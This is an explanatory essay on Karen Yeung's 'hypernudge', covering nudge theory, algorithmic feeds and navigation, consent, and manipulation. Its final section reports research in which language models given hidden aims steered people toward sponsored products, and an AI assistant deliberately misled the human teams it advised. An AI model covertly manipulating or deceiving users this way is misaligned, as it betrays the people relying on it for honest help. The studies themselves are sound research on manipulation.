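# The hypernudge: Karen Yeung on algorithmic, personalised choice architecture

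## What a hypernudge is and how it differs from a nudge

A hypernudge uses data analysis to steer people's decisions by continuously rearranging the options and information in front of them, separately for each person. Search rankings, social media feeds and navigation apps are the standard examples. Karen Yeung, then a professor of law at King's College London, coined the term in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), which first appeared online in May 2016.

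The 2017 paper is about regulation through technology. Yeung claims that commercial data systems, however intricate their software, influence people through a "deceptively simple" mechanism, the nudge.

### Nudges and regulation by design

Choice architecture is the arrangement of options and information around a person making a decision, and whoever designs that arrangement is a choice architect. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised both terms in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *The Cafeteria*, an extract from the book, gives the example of Carolyn, a choice architect who lays out the food in a cafeteria. She must put the dishes in some order, and the order she chooses can influence what people eat.

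Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A nudge also "must be easy and cheap to avoid", a condition Harvard Law School quotes in *intelligent design*, an article on their work. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Yeung quotes the definition without the important condition about avoidance.

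Nudges work because people make many decisions using mental shortcuts. In Yeung's version of the cafeteria example, the fruit is in front of the chocolate cake. Customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, so this layout can lead them to choose the fruit without anyone trying to persuade them.

Yeung brings this idea into the study of regulation. Scholars in that field often divide a control system into three parts: a standard to aim at, a way of gathering information about people's behaviour, and a way of changing it. For a speed limit, these might be the number on the sign, the camera and the fine. Design-based regulation builds the standard into an object or environment, so that nobody has to issue a command. Yeung's example is an ignition lock that prevents a car from starting until the occupants have fastened their seatbelts. She distinguishes this from technology that only helps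 a regulator, such as a CCTV camera, which gathers information but has no standard built into it.

The word "regulation" is slightly awkward for a private company. Yeung describes regulation as control that aims to address a collective problem, and a firm that ranks posts to sell advertising is not obviously trying to address one. Her comparison is more convincing as an account of how the control works than as a claim that Facebook is a kind of regulator.

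Yeung distinguishes hypernudges from data-driven systems that make the decision themselves. A ticket machine dispenses a ticket, and the software of the pay-day lender Wonga approved or refused a loan once the applicant had typed in their details. She classes these automated decisions as coercive design. Hypernudging belongs to what she calls decision guidance, in which the system offers suggestions and leaves the decision to the person. Google, for example, may rank hundreds of thousands of pages in answer to a query, and the searcher is free to open any of them. But most people look only at the first page or two, where paid listings come first and Google's own ranking follows, so whoever sets the order influences which pages they open.

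### The feedback loop

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation to show what data analysis adds. Neither compels the driver. Motorists can take the hump at speed if they accept the jolt and perhaps some damage to the car, and they can ignore the directions from Google Maps. The two systems differ in how their parts operate to control behaviour.

| Part of the system | Speed hump | Google Maps |
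|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Drive slowly here", fixed at construction | The best route at this moment, subject to constant recalculation |
| Information | None | The car's position and live traffic data |
| Change in behaviour | A jolt for anyone who drives over it fast | The next suggested turn, and a new one if the driver ignores it |

If the driver misses a turn, the software uses the car's new position to work out another route and gives a new instruction within seconds, without any official having to notice or respond. A speed hump, by contrast, stays as the builders left it. It slows an ambulance on a call as much as any other vehicle, and changing it would take a road crew.

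Each cycle of the loop has three effects. First, the software adjusts the driver's choice environment in response to their new position and growing data profile. Second, the choice architect, here Google, receives data that it can store and use for purposes unrelated to the journey. Third, the software adjusts to trends across all users. When traffic builds up on one road, it gives the next driver a different route, even though that driver has done nothing different.

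Facebook's News Feed of the same period applied the loop to information. In 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for the feed's ranking, said that a user could see a median of 1,500 stories a day and that Facebook inserted about 300 of them, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* The software scored each post by predicting how much it would interest that user, partly from reactions to earlier posts. Yeung writes that the average user has access to about 1,500 posts and looks at only 300. In Backstrom's account the software leaves out the other 1,200, but Yeung's description would also fit a reader who stops scrolling, in which case the ranking matters because it determines which posts are near the top.

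Facebook's engineers at first ranked posts in the feed by multiplying a score for the type of post by the number of friends involved, and sometimes altered the formula when users complained by email, according to Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*. The complaints were a form of feedback, but a person had to read them and change the formula by hand. Around 2011 Facebook moved to machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, and someone who clicked on many photos began to see more photos. By 2021 a ranking system with many layers personalised the feed for more than 2 billion people, according to Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*

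Yeung takes hypernudges seriously partly because of their reach. A speed hump acts on one or two vehicles at a time, while a single algorithmic hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of people at once. She concludes that hypernudging is "extraordinarily strong", but she infers this from its design and does not measure any change in behaviour. Experiments on personalised persuasion are needed to measure how large the effects are.

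### Why personalisation is not enough

Yeung calls hypernudges "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent", but she describes them more than she defines them. In a 2019 article on self-tracking devices such as fitness bands, the philosopher Lanzing drew three features from Yeung's description. Dynamism means that a hypernudge adjusts to each person in real time. Predictive capacity means that it uses collected data to forecast what a person will do, with quick feedback on whether the forecast was right. Hiddenness means that people may not notice the steering, or may not know the company's motive for it.

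In *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) asks which of these features an ordinary nudge lacks. He gives hiddenness the least weight. Algorithmic filtering can go unnoticed. In a study by the computer scientist Karrie Karahalios and others, 62.5 percent of participants did not know that Facebook screened out any posts (Illinois Grainger Engineering, *Social media algorithms*, 2015). But an ordinary nudge can go unnoticed too, and Mills cites several experiments in which nudges still worked when people knew about them. He knew of no such experiment on hypernudges.

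His main objection concerns personalisation. Behavioural scientists themselves wanted to personalise nudges, because people differ and a nudge that helps on average may harm some of them. Sunstein calls this the problem of heterogeneity. The ambulance at the speed hump is an example, so Yeung's complaint about the hump was already part of nudge theory.

Personalisation does not need much technology either. Mills gives the example of a trial by Page, Castleman and Meyer, who sent text messages to American high school students about their applications for federal student aid. The messages prompted students to start if they had not begun, to finish if they had stopped halfway, and to have their supporting documents ready if they had finished. The trial needed only a texting system that school districts already had and a short script that read the status of each application. Mills firmly rejects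 the idea that this was hypernudging, even though the messages were personalised.

The remaining differences are speed and breadth of data. The texts went out periodically and changed only if the student had made progress, whereas Google Maps changes its instructions immediately and responds to other people's movements as well as the driver's. Mills therefore redefines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", which makes a hypernudge an arrangement of nudges rather than a type of nudge.

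Taken alone, that sentence is too broad. The student reminders were also a series of nudges that changed over time, and the state of each application served as feedback. Mills can exclude them only by adding conditions from his longer comparison of the two concepts, where hypernudges always personalise by intensive methods such as machine learning and always change as fast as possible. These conditions are matters of degree, so a school that sent its texts hourly and used attendance records and the behaviour of other students would be moving towards a hypernudge. It is hard to say which of these changes would make the reminders one.

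A newer system shows that software can meet one definition of a hypernudge and may not meet another. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) describes software, built around a language model, that nudges people on sustainable energy. It classified participants by cognitive mode, stage of behaviour and attention capacity, then selected a nudging strategy and a screen layout. People with little attention capacity got simpler versions of each. The software is a system of nudges that responds to feedback, so it meets Mills's definition. Yeung's also requires data that the operator can reuse elsewhere and adjustment to trends among all users, and software can adapt to one person without either. Participants rated the system's explanations at 4.27 out of 5, which counts against making hiddenness part of the concept, though a good rating does not establish that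 people understood how the software was steering them.

### Three burdens

Mills goes on to ask what such systems cost the people inside them, and names three burdens.

A hypernudge is burdensome to avoid because it repeats. A driver who takes a speed hump fast is then done with it, as is a new driver who declines to register as an organ donor on a form where "yes" is the default. But a driver who turns right when Google Maps suggested left immediately gets another instruction, perhaps to make a U-turn, and then another, until the driver complies or switches the app off. Feeds work in much the same way, since another post replaces each one the user scrolls past. Each refusal takes a little effort, and after enough of them it is easiest to go along.

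The burden of understanding is about knowing why one is seeing what one sees. Mills considers a proposal by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues to let users set the weights in a feed's ranking formula, and writes a simple version of such a formula:

Score = Ax + By + Cz

Here x might be the number of likes a post has, y how recent it is and z its similarity to posts the user has engaged with before, while A, B and C are weights that add up to 100 percent. A user who could choose the weights still wouldn't know how the company measures similarity or what it measures recency against. The number of likes also depends on other people, who are using the ranked feed too. Real rankings also use more than three variables. A journalist's analysis in 2014 attributed 75 percent of the variation in Facebook's ranking to five variables, though Mills doubts that this result would survive statistical scrutiny.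 Backstrom had spoken in 2013 of up to 100,000 variables.

The burden of experimentation follows from how these systems learn. In Mills's more realistic formula, p(Outcome) = f(a, b, c, … N), the software uses any number of inputs to find the arrangement of choices most likely to produce an outcome the operator has set. Nobody knows in advance which inputs matter or how they combine, so the operator collects a lot of data and experiments on users. Mills cites a report by Frischmann and Selinger that Google Maps has deliberately sent drivers on slower routes to gather data about poorly mapped roads. To learn more about its users, TikTok periodically shows them videos they may not like. Ordinary nudges also go through trials, but a hypernudge's trials are part of the service and have no natural end.

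### Two hard cases

Google Maps is an odd choice for the leading example of a hypernudge. Yeung describes nudges as channelling people in directions that the choice architect prefers, but here the driver chose the destination and presumably wants to get there quickly. Thaler and Sunstein even treat route-finding as a model of good design. In a preface published by Chicago Booth, they hope for "choice engines" that would make other tasks as easy as finding the best route.

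A suggested turn may not be a nudge. The lawyers Esposito and Ferreira, in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024), count something as a nudge only if it makes use of a trait that rational choice theory disregards, such as a bias or a habit. A perfectly rational driver in an unfamiliar city would also follow the directions, so by that test a navigation app is mostly answering a question. Other writers, including Sunstein, do call such directions a nudge, and they fit the 2008 definition well enough. The detour for mapping data is a clearer case, because the company's purpose differs from the driver's while the instruction on the screen looks the same as any other. Yeung's account of the feedback loop explains how the steering works, but not whose goal it serves.

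The feed presents the opposite problem, which is how to get out of it. Mills quotes Lanzing as saying that people cannot opt out of hypernudges without quitting the service, though Lanzing wrote this of many hypernudges, not all. It was not strictly true of Facebook when Yeung was writing. In 2015 the Irish news site The Journal told readers that they could see posts in chronological order by picking "most recent" from a menu beside the feed. Where a service has no such option, people who want to escape the ranking must also leave their friends on the service, which for many people is a big loss.

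A feed this hard to avoid can still count as a nudge under the wording that Yeung quotes, since it forbids nothing and charges nothing. Even that is a little strained, because a post outside the 300 is available in principle, but a reader who does not know it exists can hardly choose it. Thaler and Sunstein's full wording also requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid. Ignoring a single post is both, but escaping the ranking altogether may be neither, in which case the feed as a whole fails the test although every item in it passes. Mills's redefinition usefully allows for this, since an arrangement of nudges need not itself be a nudge. It also means that the usual defence of nudges, that anyone can walk past the fruit and take the cake, does not automatically extend from the individual nudges to the whole system.

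The speed hump doesn't clearly meet the same condition either. Mills points out that ignoring one can lead to discomfort, damage or a collision, and that a "slow down" sign would be a better example of a nudge. According to Polytechnique Insights' *why there is no scientific consensus on the nudge*, researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as a nudge, and some even dispute that it must not be prohibitive.

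### Digital nudges and dark patterns

A digital nudge is any nudge that works through a digital interface. A pre-ticked newsletter box qualifies, even if every visitor sees the same box and no one analyses any data. Mills treats hypernudges as the part of digital nudging in which many nudges connect and change together.

A dark pattern is an interface design that works against the person using it. EU law describes dark patterns as practices that "materially distort or impair" people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices. Steering users is not enough to make a design a dark pattern, because no online interface is neutral, as Jakubek (2026) stresses in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*. Esposito and Ferreira distinguish dark patterns from hypernudges by harm to the user, which is part of the idea of a dark pattern but not of the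 definition of a hypernudge.

A hypernudge can also be a dark pattern. Esposito and Ferreira use the term "hyper-engaging dark patterns" for habit-forming hypernudges that keep people on a service longer than they intended. They find the components (infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and content fitted to past behaviour) on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. A confusing cancellation page that is identical for every customer is a dark pattern but not a hypernudge.

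## Whether consent can make hypernudging legitimate

Yeung rejects the usual defence of data-driven steering, which is that people agreed to it when they accepted a service's terms. She judges hypernudging by a liberal standard, under which power over people is legitimate only if it respects their autonomy (their capacity to run their own lives). She does not address whether some weightier interest, such as national security, could justify steering people who have not agreed.

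Yeung does not number her premises, but they come to this:

1. Hypernudges exploit cognitive weaknesses and so bypass a person's own deliberation.
2. Influence of that kind is manipulative or deceptive, so it needs the person's authorisation.
3. The usual form of authorisation, notice and consent, fails in practice.
4. Even valid consent to data processing would not waive the separate right not to be deceived.
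5. Even valid consent to the steering itself would leave harm to self-development and democracy.

### Bypassing deliberation

For Yeung, a model autonomous decision is one that a competent, fully informed person reaches by reasoning and can justify with reasons they endorse. Many nudges bypass this reasoning. For example, customers who pick the fruit because it is placed at the front have not weighed it against the cake. Yeung argues that deliberately exploiting such shortcuts shows contempt for people as reasoning beings.

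The philosopher Neil Levy denies that this route avoids reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Judging a claim by who makes it would meet this test. For example, trusting a doctor over a stranger on a medical question is a sensible shortcut.

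The same defence covers some defaults and rankings. According to *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016), consumers typically infer that an option is the default because someone thinks it is the best one. An employee who keeps a competent employer's default pension plan may be taking good advice, and so may a searcher who opens the first result, provided the results are ranked by relevance. But if an advertiser has paid for the top place, a searcher who trusts the ranking opens a page that comes first for a reason unrelated to its quality. Levy describes nudges as bringing people to choices in their own interests, so his argument does not directly cover a company that steers them for profit.

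Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that nudges respect autonomy, even when they make people more receptive to evidence. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy replies that Keeling establishes at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. This concession matters for hypernudges because Yeung objects to a particular use of nudging. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer analyses nudging as triggering a disposition to decide with a specific heuristic, and uses this to clarify the worry that nudging for private profit undermines people's ability to reason well. Even a sound heuristic can serve someone badly if another party chooses when to trigger it.

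Sunstein (2015) raises a broader objection in *The Ethics of Nudging*. He argues that it is pointless to object to nudging as such, because governments and firms inevitably nudge, and so does the weather. This is right about search results in that they must appear in some order, but a company doesn't have to recalculate that order for each person from a record of their behaviour, or pick the order that sells the most advertising. Sunstein accepts that people can reasonably object to particular nudges, and Yeung's objection is of that sort.

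### Manipulation and deception

Yeung considers three criticisms of nudges as manipulation. The first is that a choice architect may use them for illegitimate ends. The second is that exploiting a cognitive weakness deceives people even if the end is good. The third is that nudges are opaque, which critics compare to subliminal advertising. Hypernudges are more opaque because they steer people through machine-learning software that companies typically protect as a trade secret.

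Deception is the weakest of these charges as it stands. Deceiving someone normally means causing them to believe something false, and a customer who takes the fruit need not believe anything false about it. The charge fits better when a system omits relevant information. People may assume that a feed or a page of search results is a fair selection, and Yeung points out that such omissions can deceive them and are virtually impossible for them to detect.

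*Online Manipulation*, a 2019 article by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, treats manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which does not require the person to hold a false belief. It is not always obvious what has to be hidden. Zard's *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) describes how the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had disclosed a pregnancy, then used the pattern to predict which other customers were pregnant and sent them marketing such as booklets about diapers. Those customers could see the booklets but not the inference that led Target to send them.

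Yeung's account differs from the hidden-influence account on whether a nudge can manipulate people who know about it. On the hidden-influence account, manipulation has to be hidden, so an honest notice ends it, whereas on Yeung's account a disclosed nudge may still manipulate if it continues to bypass deliberation.

### Why notice and consent fails

Data protection law relies on what the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls privacy self-management, in which individuals have rights over their data and decide what to share. Research that Yeung cites suggests that people are badly placed to make these decisions. Most neither read nor understand privacy policies. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading them would take a person 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. Even a diligent reader would struggle, because harms to privacy often accumulate. People deal with hundreds of services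 one at a time, and disclosures that each look harmless can be harmful in combination.

Privacy preferences are also malleable. People are unsure what they lose by sharing data, so they look for cues, such as the default setting or what others do. Steffel and colleagues asked 363 students to imagine joining a social network and to make 20 choices about which information to share with whom. On average, students shared 6.41 items when sharing was the default and 4.81 when it was not. A consent screen is itself choice architecture, so a company can nudge people into authorising its nudges, which makes the consent model somewhat circular. Yeung adds that the word "free" makes it harder for people to judge services that take their data in exchange.

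Helen Nissenbaum identified a "transparency paradox" in privacy notices. A notice detailed enough for informed consent would overwhelm even expert readers, because the data flows keep changing, while a notice short enough to read leaves out what they need to know. Companies must also state their purposes when they collect data. According to a Microsoft privacy lawyer whom Yeung cites, this conflicts with the idea of big data, which is to collect as much as possible in the hope of finding unexpected uses later.

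Companies could write better notices and ask for consent again whenever a new purpose comes up. Yeung reports that researchers have tried to design better notices, but that people rarely used the designs, misunderstood them, or could easily get round them. Asking again deals with purposes that were unknown when people first consented, but it gives them more to read, and people with hundreds of services would probably soon click through those requests too.

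### The emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread between users. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For some users the software omitted some of their friends' posts containing positive words, and for others it omitted some containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being omitted each time the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's ID. For control groups, the software omitted a similar share of posts at random. A program then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

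| Posts held back | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The largest change amounts to about one word in a thousand. Cohen's d measures a difference in units of standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, so these effects are tiny. Kramer and his co-authors replied that at Facebook's scale in early 2013, even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

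The software picked posts at random and did not try to predict what would sway each user, so the experiment is weak evidence of how powerful hypernudges are, but it is more useful as a test of consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research, but was concerned that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

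Yeung argues that users could not reasonably have expected an experiment on their emotions, and that Facebook probably had not anticipated one either when it wrote its terms. She concedes that Facebook could have told the affected users beforehand and let them opt out. The failure of consent was therefore avoidable, at least for a single planned experiment.

### Consent to deception

If a user read the terms and validly agreed to the processing of their data, this would settle the question of informational privacy, which is control over who has access to one's personal information. Yeung argues that the same consent would not permit the company to deceive the user. The right not to be deceived is separate, and waiving it requires specific consent to the deceptive technique.

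Yeung imagines a cafeteria manager who tells customers, on a sign at the entrance, that many of them want to eat healthily but find it hard to choose well, so the manager has displayed the healthier food more prominently to make them more likely to pick it. She accepts that such a sign may stop the display from being manipulative, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere.

Yeung's online example is digital gerrymandering, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for a platform using data analysis to manipulate how its users vote. She considers two notices that might authorise it. In the first, Facebook tells users that the algorithm behind their feed serves the company's commercial success, which is too vague because it doesn't hint at the deception. In the second, Facebook tells them that the algorithm is designed to make them favour the company's preferred candidates. Users who continue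 after reading the second notice might be giving "second order consent", meaning that they agree in advance to a kind of deception whose details they will not see.

Yeung argues that people would not read the more explicit notice and that many find the service impossible to live without. Both objections apply to notice and consent in general, so the separate right not to be deceived adds less to her argument than it seems to. It raises the standard for what a notice must contain, but by her own account a notice that met the standard and that people read might be enough. A stronger objection is that an election also binds people who refused the terms or never used Facebook, and no user can consent for them.

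### Nudges that people know about

Yeung expects the cafeteria sign to weaken the nudge. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". If he is right, choice architects have to give up some effectiveness in order to be honest.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which treatments a person would want if they were too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers. Their forms came with answers already ticked, at random either for prolonging life or for comfort. Among people who learned of this only afterwards, 46.9 percent chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2 percent when it was not, averaged over five treatments, a gap of about 17 points. Among people who knew in advance, the gap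 was about 10 points (50.7 against 41.2 percent). Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still had an effect after the warning, but the effect was smaller, roughly as Bovens predicted.

Steffel and colleagues found a smaller drop when they offered free hot chocolate at an American university. Without any explanation, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default, compared with 6 percent when people had to ask for it. With a sign explaining the default and its intended effect, the figures were 90 and 2 percent. Disclosure made no reliable difference to sharing on the imaginary social network either. Across the experiments, disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was but not what they chose, because they did not know how to counter the default's influence. Asking people to say why they preferred one option or the other reduced the default's effect.

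Later results are mixed. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that volunteering a disclosure increased compliance with digital defaults. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones. The difference was 0.12 in Hedges' g, a measure similar to Cohen's d, but this result is fragile. Two corrections for publication bias made it indistinguishable from zero, another raised it to 0.40, and it disappeared in studies that included a group without any nudge. In some experiments, the disclosure also asked participants to help the researchers, which may have inflated the average.

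The five laboratory effects in the review averaged 0.01. Three came from donation experiments that Bruns and others ran in Germany and the Netherlands and published in 2018. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a field experiment that disclosed the purpose of three nudges towards healthier food, comes closest to testing Yeung's sign. For field experiments on food, Bruns and colleagues estimated the effect of disclosure at 0.02. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) challenges, on methodological grounds, the conclusion that transparency leaves nudges unchanged. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, so the findings are hard to extend to a feed that adapts to each reader.

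Bovens's claim looks overstated, at least for defaults. The cafeteria manager can probably be honest about the nudge and still sell more fruit. But this also weakens the case for notice as a protection, because people who cannot counter a nudge they know about do not regain control by learning of it. Anyone who holds that manipulation must be hidden has to accept that the whipped-cream default stopped being manipulative once the sign went up, even though it moved almost as many people as before.

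People can also know about a nudge without consenting to it. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) found that nudges work even on people who do not consent to them, but leave those people worse off.

### If surroundings always shape the self

Some practices involve no obvious deception, such as features that keep users on Facebook longer so that they see more advertising. If the company discloses these and users agree, liberal theory offers few grounds for objection. Yeung thinks this is a fault in the theory. Drawing on the legal scholar Julie Cohen, she argues that liberals assume people reason independently of their circumstances, when in fact people develop through their relationships, their culture and the technologies they use. A system that continuously arranges what people see influences what they come to want, and so what they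 will consent to.

Yeung draws on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", in which power comes from owning the means of changing behaviour. Zuboff argues that the new firms, unlike industrial ones, do not depend on the public as workers and customers, and that this lets them escape democratic scrutiny. Yeung also draws on Natasha Dow Schüll, who studied how American casinos use data to redesign their floors and machines to "give players what they want". She borrows Schüll's phrase "asymmetric collusion" for users' relationship with data companies, and suggests that their consent resembles a gambling addict's more than an autonomous person's. Yeung offers no evidence of how many users are in such a state, and the comparison hardly fits occasional users, such as someone who looks up a route twice a week.

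Yeung asks what counts as interference with a choice. A gunman who demands money interferes, but someone who takes the last seat in a bar only leaves others with fewer options. If families, schools and newspapers also shape what people want, shaping cannot be wrong in itself. Yeung gives no clear test, but her conclusion suggests one. She complains that companies arrange people's information by logics those people do not control, and she calls for enforceable constraints and democratic participation in design. Read this way, she objects to unaccountable power, and that objection is easier to defend than one to influence on the self. This reading also explains why individual consent is not enough, since one user's agreement does not make a company accountable to anyone else.

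The legal scholar Eric Goldman argued in 2006 that markets would deal with biased search engines, because users could switch to a better one. Yeung replies that users cannot see what a ranking omits, that many do not understand how rankings work, and that a handful of companies dominate the market. Goldman's argument is more plausible for navigation apps than for feeds, because a driver who keeps arriving late can try another app, while people reading a feed do not know what they missed. Competition might make compulsive use worse, since the most compelling feed would attract the most users.

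### Good nudges and decisional privacy

In an article on self-tracking devices, Lanzing relies less on consent and judges hypernudges by three criteria for good nudges, which Thaler set out in the New York Times in 2015. A nudge should be transparent and never misleading. Opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with one click. There should be good reason to believe that the encouraged behaviour will make the person better off.

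Google Maps would usually meet these criteria, but sending a driver on a detour to collect mapping data would fail, because the driver does not know about it and arrives later. A feed with no chronological option fails the opt-out criterion, and, as Mills points out, each refusal brings another nudge, which makes the failure worse. Lanzing is more pessimistic, arguing that hypernudges have trouble meeting each of the three criteria because the steering is hidden and the companies behind it have commercial motives.

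Lanzing adds the idea of decisional privacy, which is protection against unwanted interference with one's decisions. What counts as unwanted depends on the relationship. For example, a partner may comment on how someone raises their children, but an employer may not. An app might advise a user to drink less and recommend self-help books, nearby doctors and insurance policies. Lanzing regards this as a violation even though the user can ignore all of it, because people do not reasonably expect companies with commercial motives to intervene in decisions about their health.

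Decisional privacy explains better than deception does why consent to data collection is not consent to steering. People can let a fitness band count their steps without inviting its maker to influence what they buy, and the maker can overstep without deceiving them. The weak point of the decisional privacy argument is its appeal to reasonable expectations, because expectations change. People who buy a fitness band presumably want some advice about their health, and the more such advice companies give, the more people will expect it. Interference that everyone has come to expect would then no longer violate decisional privacy, even if companies steered people in the same way as before.

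## How strongly personalised AI systems steer people

Yeung addresses only the critics who find nudges manipulative, leaving aside those who doubt that nudges work. She calls hypernudging "extraordinarily strong" to argue that soft power need not be weak. Her reasons are that a nudge gains force when software fits it to the person, when it is adjusted in real time, and when it reaches millions of people at once.

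The strength of steering has no obvious definition. In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills and Sætra (2022) use "potency" to mean the share of people who choose the option that the choice architect wants. By this measure, a navigation app that nearly every driver obeys would be highly potent, even if most of those drivers would have taken the same road without it. Experiments usually use a more useful measure, how far people's choices differ from those of a comparable group that did not get the nudge.

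### Ordinary nudges

A single nudge can be very strong without any data analysis. Mills and Sætra cite research by Johnson and Goldstein on European countries that register people as organ donors by default, where around 98 to 99 percent of people end up as donors.

The average nudge is much weaker, and researchers disagree about how much weaker. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43, which is small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish trials that worked, and when Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this publication bias, they got 0.04, which is close to zero. They also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

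DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem in *RCTs to Scale* by collecting 126 trials that two American nudge units had run, published or not, covering about 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised uptake of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. A gain of 1.4 points can easily justify the cost of rewording a letter, but hypernudges would have to be far stronger to fit Yeung's description.

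### What personalisation adds

The largest test of personalised persuasion by AI found that personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

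Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on earlier conversations along with details such as age and party, or used those details to select its replies. Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Other changes mattered more:

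| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training (training after the initial stage) | 3.50 |
| Using ten times the computing power to train the model (predicted) | 1.59 |

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, got a similar result with everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o about matters such as money, health or relationships. For some participants, the model had a hidden aim that was either harmful (such as steering them towards sponsored products) or benign (such as pointing out cheaper alternatives). For some, it also had a profile of their personality, values and circumstances. When the aim was harmful, participants' beliefs moved 10.38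 points in the intended direction with the profile and 9.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Beliefs moved an average of 5.83 points towards the hidden aim across all the conditions that had one, compared with 1.44 points in the groups without one. Benign aims, however, produced no reliable movement. Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but they also suggest that people may already have agreed with the benign advice and had little room to move towards it.

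These results are evidence against the idea that a detailed profile makes an argument much more convincing, but they are weaker evidence about feeds and search results. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalisation can help only to the extent that people respond differently to the same message. People seem to respond to political arguments in fairly similar ways. But a football fan and a gardener click on very different posts, and a route that suits one driver is useless to another, so personalisation should matter more when software chooses what to show.

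Some evidence from advertising suggests that personalisation makes persuasion more effective. In 2017 Matz and colleagues reported that adverts matched to Facebook users' personalities produced up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook's own software influences who sees each advert, so the groups may not have been comparable.

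In the chatbot studies, even the "generic" conversations were partly personal, because a language model replies to what the person has just written. This weakens the comparison, and Shen and colleagues suggest it may be why the profile added so little.

### What real-time adaptation adds

In the 2020 paper *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed that software could learn to steer people's choices by adjusting to them. They first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game until it could predict a player's next move. They then used this network as a simulated player to train a second network, which they rewarded whenever the simulated player did what they wanted.

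In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, either of which might pay out. The second network assigned the payouts to steer people towards one option, but it had to give both options the same number overall. It learned to place the other option's payouts on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players rarely collected them. Real players chose the favoured option about 70 percent of the time.

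This is close to a small-scale hypernudge, since the software recorded each choice and used it to adjust the next one. But the stakes were low, and the 70 percent figure reflects the whole rigged game, so it does not show how much the continuous adjustment contributed.

A later experiment, *Learning to Lie* (2025), tested an AI assistant that tried to worsen the decisions of the human teams it advised. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds and then attacked for fifteen, using either a model of the team based on psychological theory or one learned from data. Scores fell below the level projected from the first ten rounds, but the fall was statistically significant only for the assistant with the learned model, which also did more damage. This supports Yeung's emphasis on data, but the experiment had only 25 teams and tested misleading advice rather than rearranged options.

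Comparing a conversation with a fixed message is a rougher test, but it has been done with far more people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. Some of this gain may come from the extra time and information in a conversation.

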